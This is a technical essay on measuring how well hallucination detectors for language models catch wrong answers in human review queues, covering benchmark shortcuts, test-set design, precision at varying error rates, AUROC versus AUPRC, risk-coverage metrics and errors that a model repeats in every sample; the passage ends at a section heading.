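Accurate labels don't help if something other than the error reveals which answers are wrong. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for such clues in six benchmarks in *PARALLAX*. They ran 22 detectors on Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller selection on eleven other open models. Four of the benchmarks place a correct answer and a wrong one in the prompt. In HaluEval, for instance, ChatGPT wrote the pairs. A detector can do well on such data by recognising the style of deliberately written falsehoods, which a review queue would never contain.

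A control baseline compared only the wording of the two answers, with no access to the model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on a medical set and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. A probe called DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers, but 0.62 when the test was repeated with answers that the model wrote itself.

The version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a contradiction classifier averaged 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.56 on HaluBench over the twelve models, hardly better than chance and far below the 0.790 average that Farquhar and colleagues found for semantic entropy. The TruthfulQA result is weak evidence of how the method would perform in a review queue, because the answers came from reference pairs and not from the models being tested, so samples from those models can't show how their own mistakes vary.

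The HaluBench result is more worrying, but the preprint is inconsistent about that set. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the wording baseline as close to chance on it, but their main table gives 0.77. They also write that every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on source passages, although the table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is strong evidence that supplied answers can inflate a result, but the ranking of detectors is less certain.

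When a test set mixes answers from several models, a detector can also score well by identifying which model wrote each answer. Suppose model X is wrong half the time and model Y a tenth of the time, and each supplies the same number of answers. A detector that gives every answer from X a score of 1 and every answer from Y a score of 0 has an AUROC of 0.5 on each model separately but 0.74 on the pooled set, because X's answers are wrong more often. *Grounding Probes* acknowledges that pooled evaluation inflates all of its headline results. Telling models apart doesn't help in a queue that serves only one model, so the test should contain only that model's answers, generated with the queue's own prompt and settings.

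Before trusting its own test set, a team can score the answers by length alone and see how far the detector improves on that.

### Separate answers for tuning and testing

Building a detector involves choosing settings such as the disagreement score, the number of samples and the threshold. If a team chooses them using the same answers on which it later reports recall, the reported recall will be too high. Suppose twenty configurations all have a true recall of 70 percent, and the team tries each on 50 wrong answers. Some will look better than others by chance, and if the results were independent, the best would show a recall of about 82 percent on average. Real configurations tested on the same answers give related results, so the excess would be smaller, but it would not disappear. The team can avoid this problem by choosing on a tuning set and measuring once on a test set that played no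 part in the choice.

Questions about one document should all go into the same set. If a model misreads an abbreviation in a patient's record, several answers about that record may be wrong in the same way. Splitting them between tuning and testing lets the team adjust the detector to a mistake that recurs in the test. TruthfulQA poses a similar problem as Hussain and Kantarcioglu used it, with one right and one wrong answer to each of 817 questions. They describe an 80–20 split that kept the proportion of wrong answers equal in both parts, but this does not by itself keep the two answers to a question together. If the split assigned answers at random, about four in five test answers would have the other answer to the same question in the training data.

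Answers to related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent answers. With ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.2 between results within a document, 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 360 independent ones. The small number of wrong answers is usually a bigger source of uncertainty about recall. In *Grounding Probes*, one model produced only 42 faulty responses out of 450. If a detector caught 29 of those 42, its recall would be 69 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 54 to 81 percent. To measure a recall of 70 percent to within 10 points either way, a team needs about 80 wrong answers. At an error rate of 1 percent, that means labelling about 8,000 answers.

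### Reweighting an unequal sample

Teams avoid that expense by including more wrong answers than they would meet in use. The versions of HaluEval and HaluBench that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used each had 250 wrong and 250 correct answers. A sample like this can still give valid estimates of recall and the false alarm rate, because recall is calculated only from wrong answers and the false alarm rate only from correct ones. Precision is calculated from both groups, so it has to be corrected for the real error rate. The detector in the running example flags 175 of the 250 wrong answers and 50 of the 250 correct ones, which gives an apparent precision of 78 percent. If the real error rate is 10 percent, each wrong answer should count for 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and each correct answer for 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The weighted counts of flagged answers are then 35 wrong and 90 correct, so precision is 28 percent.

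A different correction applies when the team uses scores to select which answers to label. Suppose the team labels all 250 flagged answers from the original 1,000 but only one in five of the 750 unflagged ones. It finds 70 errors among the flagged answers and 6 among the 150 unflagged ones it checked. Without weights, recall appears to be 70/76, or 92 percent. But each error found among the unflagged answers represents five, so the best estimate is 30 missed errors and a recall of 70/100, or 70 percent. This works only if the team picks the unflagged answers at random, and the same is true for audits of a live queue.

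### Precision at different error rates

The correction for precision can be written as a formula. Out of N answers with error rate π, the number of wrong answers is Nπ, and a detector with recall r flags Nπr of them. There are N(1 − π) correct answers, and a detector with false alarm rate f flags N(1 − π)f of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the total, and N cancels:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

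The table applies this to 1,000 answers, with recall at 70 percent and the false alarm rate at 20 percent throughout.

| Error rate | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Length of queue | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 511 | 54 | 565 | 90% |
| 50% | 350 | 100 | 450 | 78% |
| 30% | 210 | 140 | 350 | 60% |
| 10% | 70 | 180 | 250 | 28% |
| 1% | 7 | 198 | 205 | 3.4% |

When the error rate falls from 10 to 1 percent, the queue shrinks by less than a fifth, because false alarms already made up most of it. Reviewers then read about 29 answers for each error they find, which takes nearly three hours at six minutes an answer. To keep precision at 28 percent with the same recall, the detector would need a false alarm rate of 1.8 percent instead of 20 percent.

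The 73 percent row corresponds to the error rate of WikiBio, where 1,392 of the 1,908 sentences contain an error. The yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 93.4 percent on that set, compared with the 73 percent expected by chance. The same score would be a much larger improvement over chance in a hospital queue where errors are rare.

*Automatic Hallucination detection with SelfCheckGPT NLI*, a post by the software company Mithril Security, reports perfect precision on WikiBio above a certain score and concludes that the method can detect errors reliably. It doesn't mention that most of the sentences are wrong, and without that context the figure is easily misread. A detector with 99 percent precision and 80 percent recall on WikiBio would, by the formula, have a false alarm rate of 2.2 percent, or about 11 of the 516 correct sentences. At an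 error rate of 1 percent, the same detector would have a precision of 27 percent, so nearly three in four flags would be false alarms, though the queue might still be useful.

Comparisons between benchmarks have the same weakness. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) tests SelfCheckGPT, with Mistral 7B making the yes-or-no judgements, on WikiBio and on a set of competition mathematics problems. The ranking score, which measures how well the method orders passages by accuracy, falls from 74 on WikiBio to 17 on the mathematics, even though the areas, 91 and 92 percent, suggest that the detector is equally good at finding wrong sentences in both. *FactSelfCheck* gives the yes-or-no version an area of only 47 percent on another set, FavaMultiSamples, but this does not mean the detector is half as good there, since the area expected by chance may also be much lower.

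### When the errors themselves change

The precision formula assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same when the error rate changes. This holds if the different kinds of wrong answers occur in the same proportions as before, and the different kinds of correct answers do too. A team can then keep its measured recall and false alarm rate and put the new error rate into the formula. A new model or a new group of users will often change the kinds of error as well as the error rate.

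Suppose that, of the 100 wrong answers in the running example, 80 vary between samples and 20 are ones the model repeats almost every time. The detector catches 68 of the first group and 2 of the second, so its recall is 70 percent. A new version of the model then gets 60 of the 80 varying cases right but still makes the 20 repeated mistakes, which lowers the error rate from 10 to 4 percent. If recall had stayed at 70 percent, precision would be 13 percent and the detector would miss 12 errors. Instead, it catches 17 varying errors and 2 repeated ones, so recall falls to 48 percent, precision is 9 percent and the detector misses 21 errors.

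The false alarm rate could also change, in either direction. A better model may agree with itself more often when it is right, which would reduce false alarms. If that rate fell from 20 to 12 percent in this example, precision would be 14 percent, slightly above the 13 percent that the formula predicted. A team that monitored only precision might conclude that only the error rate had changed, when recall had also dropped by more than 20 points.

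AUROC can help tell the two kinds of change apart because it does not depend on the error rate. Using GPT-4o-mini's labels, Janiak and colleagues found that semantic entropy on Llama's answers had an AUROC of 0.83 for trivia questions, where 29 percent of answers were wrong, and 0.74 for questions from Google searches, where 57 percent were wrong. The model and the detector were the same, and each set had more than 3,600 questions. The difference must come from the answers or from how well GPT-4o-mini labels them, and adjusting for the error rate would not remove it.

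Manakul and colleagues also ran a harder test on WikiBio that changed both the definition of an error and the error rate. They counted only entirely wrong sentences as errors and left out the 32 passages made up solely of such sentences. The error rate fell from 73 to 30 percent, and the yes-or-no version's area under the precision-recall curve fell from 93 to 53 percent. Part of the fall in area follows from the lower error rate. But the 631 partly wrong sentences now counted as correct and made up 55 percent of the correct group, so flagging one of them counted as a false alarm. The published areas are not enough to separate the two effects.

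A team can measure recall and the false alarm rate for each type of question in its own data to see whether these rates have changed or only the mix of questions has. If both rates are stable within every type and only the mix has changed, the team can reweight its old results to match the new mix. If the rates have changed within a type, as they might after a model update, the team needs newly labelled answers from the new model.

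## Comparing detectors with curves and areas

Recall, the false alarm rate and precision each describe a detector at one threshold. A team that is still choosing between detectors, or doesn't yet know how many reviews it can do, has to compare them over many thresholds. Researchers do this by drawing a curve through a detector's operating points, and they often reduce the curve to the area under it. The area makes detectors easy to rank, but the ranking can be wrong for a particular queue.

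### Two curves from the same counts

The detector in the running example flags 250 of 1,000 answers. Suppose a higher threshold gives 40 percent recall with 5 percent false alarms, and a lower one gives 90 percent recall with 50 percent false alarms. The last row of the table shows a threshold so low that every answer goes to review.

| Flagged answers | Wrong | Correct | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
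|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 40 | 45 | 40% | 5% | 47% |
| 250 | 70 | 180 | 70% | 20% | 28% |
| 540 | 90 | 450 | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate. It starts at zero on both axes, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at 100 percent on both. A detector that scored answers at random would flag equal shares of wrong and correct answers at every threshold, so its curve would be the diagonal and its area 0.5. With straight lines between the points in the table, the area consists of four strips, each with its width multiplied by its average height:

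$$0.05(0.20)+0.15(0.55)+0.30(0.80)+0.50(0.95)\approx 0.81$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is about 0.8, so a random wrong answer outranks a random correct one about four times in five. Straight lines between points on the curve are the right choice when all the answers between two thresholds have the same score, because a reviewer who picked among those tied answers at random would, on average, move along the line.

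The precision-recall curve uses the same counts but plots precision against recall. Joining its points with straight lines gives the wrong precision between them. Halfway in recall between the first two rows, the detector has flagged 55 wrong answers and about 112 correct ones, so its precision is 33 percent, but a straight line would give 38 percent. Precision is also undefined at the left end of the curve, where the detector flags nothing. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013) count at least four distinct methods of computing the area under the curve.

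Two AUPRC values are comparable only if they were calculated by the same method, because the choice of method can affect the value more than the choice of detector. For the three thresholds in the table, ordering ties at random gives an AUPRC of 0.35. A step curve, which uses the precision at the right-hand end of each interval, gives 0.32. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from an assumed precision of 100 percent at zero recall, gives 0.46. The values differ this much because the example has only three thresholds, and a detector that counts matches among five or ten samples also has few.

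### Equal areas, different queues

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but find very different numbers of errors in the same number of reviews. Suppose detectors A and B each score the 1,000 answers as either high or low. Reviewers start with the high-scoring answers and choose at random among ties.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a high score | 64 wrong, 36 correct | 96 wrong, 324 correct |
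| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Errors found in 100 reviews | 64 | 23 |
| Errors found in 420 reviews | 77 | 96 |

A team with ten hours, enough for 100 reviews at six minutes each, should use detector A. A team with 42 hours should use detector B, which would miss 4 errors compared with 23 for A. The two detectors have the same AUROC because A's advantage on short queues exactly balances B's on long ones. A's AUPRC is twice B's, so choosing by AUPRC would give the team with 42 hours the wrong detector.

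### Which area suits rare errors

Many textbooks and papers recommend AUPRC over AUROC when the thing to detect is rare. The usual argument is that a low false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when one group is much larger than the other. With 900 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 5 percent looks small on an ROC plot but puts 45 correct answers in the queue, more than the 40 wrong ones. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that readers of ROC plots draw wrong conclusions from such data because they misread the low false alarm rate. A recent guide to metrics, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), repeats the point and recommends the precision-recall curve for skewed data.

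The argument is a sound warning about reading plots, but it doesn't establish that the area under one curve ranks detectors better than the area under the other. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that the ROC curve is robust to imbalance, while the precision-recall curve is highly sensitive to it. If the detector in the running example keeps the same recall and false alarm rate at each threshold, its AUROC is 0.81 whether errors make up 50, 10 or 1 percent of answers, but its AUPRC falls from 0.80 to 0.35 to 0.05.

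Dividing AUPRC by the error rate doesn't remove its dependence on that rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to compare probes on language models with different error rates, since a random detector's AUPRC equals the error rate. For the running detector the ratio is 1.6 at an error rate of 50 percent, 3.5 at 10 percent and 5.0 at 1 percent, although the detector separates wrong from correct answers equally well at all three. At an error rate of 50 percent, the ratio can't exceed 2 even for a perfect detector.

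The most thorough reply comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove a formula that expresses both areas in the same terms. Take each wrong answer in turn, set the threshold at its score, and note the false alarm rate f(t) and the share of all answers flagged, q(t). With π as the error rate and averages taken over the wrong answers:

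$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}[f(t)]$$

$$\text{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

Apart from the fixed factor for the error rate, the only difference is the division by q(t). In the running example, q is 0.085 at the highest of the three thresholds and 0.54 at the lowest, so a one-point change in the false alarm rate counts about six times as much at the highest threshold as at the lowest. AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the queue, and would do so even if half of all answers were wrong.

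A second theorem concerns small repairs to the ranking, in which a wrong answer swaps places with the correct answer just above it. Each swap adds the same amount to AUROC, here 1/90,000, but the gain in AUPRC depends on the position. Moving the first wrong answer from second place to first raises the precision at that point from 50 to 100 percent. Moving the 90th wrong answer from place 540 to 539 raises it by about 0.03 percentage points, about 1,600 times less. McDermott and colleagues state that a repair higher in the ranking always adds more to AUPRC, which is slightly too strong. In a list of ten correct answers followed by a wrong, a correct and a wrong one, moving the last answer up one place adds more than moving the eleventh up one place. But the rule holds when precision falls as the queue grows, as in the running example.

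Their third theorem covers groups with different error rates. When errors in one group are rare enough, the repair that raises AUPRC most lies entirely within the other group. In a simulation with two groups, where 5 percent and 1 percent of cases were positive, changing the ranking to raise AUPRC mostly helped the first group, and in the more realistic of two versions it lowered AUROC in the second. Changing the ranking to raise overall AUROC helped both. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates. The proof also assumes that scores in the group with rarer errors are calibrated probabilities, but a disagreement score of 0.4 doesn't mean a 40 percent chance of error. The concern still applies to a hospital queue that mixes answers about drug targets, which are often wrong, with answers about doses, which are rarely wrong. Choosing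 a detector by AUPRC could favour one that finds more wrong targets but no more wrong doses.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that never made the claim. Many had applied an argument about curves to areas, even though an area doesn't show the separate operating points that a curve does.

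They advise preferring AUROC when missed errors are the bigger problem and AUPRC when false alarms are. In cancer screening, for example, the threshold will be low, so mistakes near the top of the list don't affect who is missed. A drug company choosing a few molecules for costly experiments cares only about the top. This advice is harder to apply to a high-stakes review queue, where the harm from missed errors favours a low threshold but a shortage of reviewers may force a high one. Detector A, which had the higher AUPRC, was better for the team with ten hours, even though a missed error may harm a patient. AUROC is the safer of the two areas for a first comparison, because it doesn't change with the error rate and doesn't favour the top of the list. Once the team knows its review load, it shouldn't use either area to choose a detector.

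Some researchers would fix one rate and compare the other. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for its own purpose and maximizes recall while limiting the share of flags that are false. *Position* (2026), an argument about uncertainty scores for language models, proposes recall at a false alarm rate below 0.1 percent, on the grounds that one validated high-risk error makes a system unsafe. The metric doesn't fit that concern well, because it limits false alarms but not missed errors. With 900 correct answers, it would allow no false alarms. Yeats and colleagues also report the false alarm rate at 90 percent recall, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know. For the running detector, that rate is 50 percent.

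### A low AUROC blamed on rare errors

The same confusion about error rates can lead researchers to excuse a weak detector. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends semantic entropy by rewording each question three ways, sampling eight answers to each version, and grouping the answers by combining exact matches, similarity and entailment. The researchers tested the method on 500 trivia questions and 500 questions from SQuAD, a set based on encyclopedia passages. The models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, answered the SQuAD questions both with and without the passages. The method did worse with the passages, which the researchers explain by saying that "low AUROC reflects rare hallucinations".

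The paper doesn't give error rates, but its F1 scores can be used to calculate upper limits on them. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). Any detector can be set to flag everything, so its best F1 should be at least that high. For Llama with passages, the lowest best F1 score of any detector is 0.276, so at most 16 percent of Llama's answers were wrong. The other limits in the table are calculated the same way.

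| Questions | Model | Error rate, at most | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, with rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with passages | Llama | 16% | 0.614 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD with passages | Qwen | 7.5% | 0.533 | 0.705 |
| Trivia | Llama | 30% | 0.828 | 0.871 |
| Trivia | Qwen | 39% | 0.817 | 0.887 |
| SQuAD without passages | Llama | 79% | 0.766 | 0.806 |
| SQuAD without passages | Qwen | 71% | 0.669 | 0.754 |

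On the trivia questions and on SQuAD without passages, several weak methods have almost the same F1, which is what would happen if each scored best by flagging nearly everything. The true error rates there are therefore probably close to the limits. If rare errors lowered AUROC, it should be lower on the trivia questions than on SQuAD without passages, but it is higher for both models and both methods.

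Rare errors make AUROC less certain. At an error rate of 7.5 percent, Qwen gave at most about 37 wrong answers to the 500 questions with passages, and a standard approximation puts the 95 percent interval around its AUROC of 0.705 at roughly 0.61 to 0.80. Mislabelled correct answers also lower the measured AUROC more when true errors are few. But the simplest explanation for the low AUROC is that the model makes a different kind of error when it can read the passage. If it misreads a sentence, it may do so in every sample, and the detector then finds no disagreement. A team that accepted the paper's explanation would blame the metric for what could well be a weakness of the detector on document-based questions, which are common in clinics and law firms.

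### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve describes the answers released without review, whereas ROC and precision-recall curves describe which answers are sent to review. Coverage is the share of all answers that are released, and selective risk is the share of released answers that are wrong. The running example gives these points on the curve.

| Flagged answers | Coverage | Wrong answers released | Selective risk |
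|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 85 | 91.5% | 60 | 6.6% |
| 250 | 75% | 30 | 4.0% |
| 540 | 46% | 10 | 2.2% |

A team can read an operating point from such a curve. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports the largest coverage that keeps risk below a set budget. Among the thresholds in the table, the largest coverage within a 5 percent budget is 75 percent. *SpanUQ* (2026), which scores short spans of text with a probe, bases its curve on human labels that were not used in training. Withholding the most uncertain 20 percent of spans reduced the error rate among the rest from 18.6 to 10.5 percent. Of every 1,000 spans, 186 were wrong, and 84 of those were among the 800 kept, so recall was about 55 percent.

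The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. With ties broken at random, the detector in the running example has an AURC of about 0.035, compared with 0.100 for random scores. Even perfect scores would have an AURC of 0.005, because any coverage above 90 percent must include some errors. Subtracting this 0.005 from the detector's AURC gives its excess area (E-AURC), about 0.030.

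Rejection accuracy is the accuracy of the answers that remain after the system rejects the uncertain ones, or one minus the selective risk. The area under its curve, AURAC, comes from the original semantic entropy study. Random scores would achieve an AURAC of 0.900, so the running detector's 0.965 is less impressive than it looks. Papers are also inconsistent about the name and its meaning. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) uses AURAC for accuracy after abstaining from the less confident answers, although one sentence of its definition describes the remaining answers as those with entropy above the threshold. A survey, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), calls the area under an accuracy-rejection curve AUARC.

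Tong and colleagues reverse the usual measure by discarding the answers least likely to be wrong and reporting the share of errors among the rest, which is a precision. Semantic entropy on Llama scores 0.222 on SQuAD with passages and 0.888 without them, largely because errors are much more common without them. A reader who expected the usual definition would take 0.222 to mean that most of the answers kept for users were wrong.

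### Strict error targets on medical questions

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared several of these metrics on the same detectors in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They used three question sets: general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions based on research abstracts (BioASQ), and medical exam questions converted from multiple choice to open answers (MedicalQA). Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, answered 1,000 questions from each set. The researchers used the same temperatures and number of samples as Farquhar and colleagues, and a language model judged the answers. For each model and set, they used 70 percent of the questions for training, 15 percent for choosing thresholds and 15 percent for testing.

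Besides the two areas and E-AURC, the researchers measured target calibration error. The team first picks a target, such as 10 percent wrong among released answers, and finds the threshold that releases the most answers while meeting it on the tuning questions. It then applies that threshold to the test questions and records how far the actual error rate is from the target. Target calibration error is the average of that distance over targets from 5 to 30 percent:

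$$\text{TCE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[\,|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)-\alpha|\,\right]$$

Here α is the target and R_test(α) is the selective risk on the test questions. The table gives the results for semantic entropy, averaged over the four models. Each error rate is 100 percent minus the models' average reported accuracy.

| Question set | Error rate | AUROC | AUPRC | E-AURC | Target calibration error |
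|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 39% | 0.826 | 0.732 | 0.094 | 0.084 |
| BioASQ | 56% | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| MedicalQA | 79% | 0.702 | 0.880 | 0.206 | 0.411 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.760 on BioASQ to 0.702 on MedicalQA, while its AUPRC rose from 0.771 to 0.880. But a random detector's AUPRC would also rise, from about 0.56 to about 0.79, so semantic entropy's lead over chance shrank from 0.21 to less than 0.10. AUPRC alone would therefore give the misleading impression that semantic entropy works best on medical exam questions. E-AURC also shows a weaker result on MedicalQA. By the usual formula for random order, semantic entropy removed about 55 percent of the avoidable area on BioASQ and 38 percent on MedicalQA.

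A good AUROC didn't guarantee that a detector could meet a strict error target. Semantic entropy's best AUROC on BioASQ was 0.811, with Ministral 8B. Yet with the same model and dataset, no entropy-based method got selective risk below 15 percent at any useful coverage. When the researchers tuned a threshold to a strict target, the actual error rate stayed well above it.

Ties at the bottom of the scale can produce such a floor. Suppose the 460 answers in the running example that stay below the lowest threshold all have a score of zero, and 10 of them are wrong. The smallest group the detector can release then has a selective risk of 2.2 percent, so a team with a target of 1 percent would have to send every answer to review. The 10 wrong answers are self-consistent errors, which the model repeats in every sample. Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen's trivia answers, both correct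 and wrong, had scores of zero.

Their remedy was to combine the entropy with the score of a probe. For Qwen on trivia, this raised AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910. Compared with semantic entropy itself, the combination raised the four-model average AUROC on trivia from 0.826 to 0.839, but lowered it on BioASQ from 0.760 to 0.744 and on MedicalQA from 0.702 to 0.691. These results support a narrower claim than the paper makes. It describes the improvement as consistent across all three sets, with MedicalQA as the main exception. AUPRC rose on all three. By the theorem of McDermott and colleagues, a rise in AUPRC with a fall in AUROC suggests that errors were ranked better near the top of the queue and worse further down, where a team looking for the last few errors most needs a good ranking. Target calibration error also got worse on BioASQ, from 0.109 to 0.156, mostly because of Qwen.

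Target calibration error is the same whether the error rate is three points below the target or three points above it, although only the higher rate puts extra wrong answers in front of patients. The metric also penalizes releasing nothing. For Gemma on MedicalQA, six of the seven methods have the same value, 0.657, which is close to the gap between Gemma's error rate of 83 percent and the average target of 17.5 percent. A system that withheld every answer at every target would score about the same. That would be a failure for a chatbot, but in a review queue it would mean full human review, which is slow but safe. An average of 0.411 therefore doesn't mean that 41 percent more wrong answers reached users.

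The test sets were also small, with 150 questions each. A threshold with 20 percent coverage releases 30 answers, too few to check a 5 percent target closely, because a single wrong answer moves the selective risk by more than three percentage points. The models were wrong on 28 to 83 percent of the questions, far more often than any hospital would accept, and Phillips and colleagues note that larger models may fail differently. The experiment shows that a detector can have a respectable AUROC even when no threshold meets the target, but it doesn't establish how high the floor on selective risk would be for a current frontier model.

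### What an evaluation should report

A buyer comparing detectors for a review queue needs to see the part of the curve around the threshold the queue will use. Several papers already report single points on the curve. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists coverage at a given accuracy, the false alarm rate at a fixed coverage, and recall at a fixed low false alarm rate. One point is too few when scores tie, because moving to the next threshold may add more than a hundred reviews. The report should also include the thresholds on either side, each with its recall, false alarm rate and number of flags per 1,000 answers.

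An evaluation that gives an area should also give the error rate of the test set. Without it, a reader can't tell whether an AUPRC of 0.88 is good. The evaluation should also include how it handled ties and, for AURAC, which answers it kept.

Each rate also needs an interval. For the running detector at 250 flags, the 95 percent interval is about 60 to 78 percent for recall, 18 to 23 percent for the false alarm rate and 23 to 34 percent for precision. For areas, researchers usually compute intervals with the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets from the original one with replacement and recomputes the area each time. Till and colleagues resample the models' responses as well as the questions, so their intervals include the random variation in the detector's own samples.

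When two detectors score the same answers, they should be compared using a confidence interval for the difference between their results. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) computes this interval for AUROC by using the same resamples for both detectors, and the same approach works for recall at a planned review load. Suppose one detector catches 70 of 100 wrong answers and another catches 76, with 64 caught by both. The difference is 6 points, with an interval from about −2 to 14. Treating the two results as independent would ignore how often the detectors succeed and fail on the same answers, and would widen the interval to about −6 to 18. Either way, 100 wrong answers are too few to show that the second detector is better.

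## Errors the model repeats in every sample

A self-consistent error, which the model repeats in every sample, has a disagreement score of zero, the same as a correct answer that every sample gives. Suppose a company's revenue rises from $200 million to $250 million and an analyst asks a model for the growth rate. The correct answer is 25 percent. A model that divides the increase by the later figure instead of the earlier one will answer 20 percent, and if it makes the same mistake every time, all the samples will agree on 20 percent.

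### The cap on recall

For a score that counts matches, the lowest threshold that doesn't send everything to review flags every answer that at least one sample contradicts. It catches all the wrong answers except the self-consistent errors, which therefore set the highest recall that the detector can reach without full review:

$$r_{\max}=1-\frac{\text{self-consistent errors}}{\text{all errors}}$$

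Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured both quantities for three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The questions come from FinQA, a set that financial analysts wrote about excerpts from company filings. Each question asks for a number, such as a change or a ratio, that the model must compute from a table and text. Each model answered about 6,100 questions at temperature zero, and Wang compared each served answer with eight resamples at temperature 0.7. Two answers matched if they were within 2 percent of each other, after allowing for differences of scale such as 0.25 and 25 percent.

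| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and correct | 64% | 58% | 30% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 19% | 14% | 5% |
| Some disagreement, correct | 6% | 10% | 30% |
| Some disagreement, wrong | 11% | 18% | 35% |
| Review load when flagging any disagreement | 17% | 28% | 65% |
| Highest recall short of full review | 37% | 56% | 88% |
| Error rate among unanimous answers | 23% | 19% | 14% |

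The first four rows are Wang's rounded shares of all answers, and the last three are calculated from them. Using Wang's exact counts of unanimous wrong answers instead changes the recall figures by less than two points and raises the lowest error rate among unanimous answers from 14 to 15 percent.

Qwen is the most accurate of the three models, but its errors are the hardest to catch. Flagging every disagreement sends 170 of 1,000 Qwen answers to review and releases 190 wrong ones. For Llama, the same rule sends 650 answers to review and releases 50 wrong ones. A team that chose its model by accuracy or queue length would pick Qwen and release almost four times as many errors as it would with Llama.

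Reviewers could exceed the cap only by choosing among answers with identical scores. If they chose at random from Qwen's unanimous answers, they would have to review 87 percent of all answers to find 90 percent of the errors.

The cap depends partly on the sampling settings. Wang sampled each token only from the most likely candidates that together hold 80 percent of the probability. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 73 and 27 percent at temperature 1. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, the likelier token rises above 80 percent at temperature 0.7 and the other never appears. The models reasoned step by step, so their answers could still diverge at other tokens, but looser settings would probably have produced more disagreement on both correct and wrong answers.

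Some of the self-consistent errors may be labelling mistakes. Wang estimates that 4 to 6 percent of the labels are wrong, with about as many correct answers marked wrong as wrong answers marked correct. When a correct answer is marked wrong, the samples will usually agree and the case will be counted as a unanimous error. These cases matter most for Llama, which has few unanimous errors.

### What follows from the definition

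In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors. For each wrong answer they drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the served answer. They then built two test sets for each of four models, one in which every error was self-consistent and one in which none was. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of correct ones. The questions covered trivia and school science.

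Semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied across samples. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, falling below chance in six of eight tests.

Much of that drop follows from the way Tan and colleagues selected the errors. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of exactly zero, none of them can score higher than a correct answer. They can only tie with the correct answers that also score zero, and a tie counts as half. With z as the share of correct answers that score zero:

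$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{z}{2}$$

The AUROC therefore can't exceed 0.5, and a value of 0.45 means 90 percent of the correct answers were unanimous too. The two results slightly above 0.5 could arise if the detector's ten samples differed from the 15 that defined the group. A team learns little about semantic entropy from these figures, because any score based on agreement would do badly on errors chosen because the samples agreed.

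The results for methods that use no extra samples are more informative, because they don't follow from the definition of self-consistent errors. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.86 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.67 to 0.85 on errors that varied and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors therefore resemble correct answers in ways other than their consistency across samples.

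The cap on recall depends on the share of errors that are self-consistent. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In larger models, the errors that varied between samples were much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore have a lower cap, just as recall fell after the model update in the earlier example.

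The low temperature may explain some of this, because it makes less likely answers rarer in the samples. If larger models put more probability on one answer, some of their errors would count as self-consistent at temperature 0.5 even though sampling at temperature 1 would produce inconsistent answers.

### Post-training and confident errors

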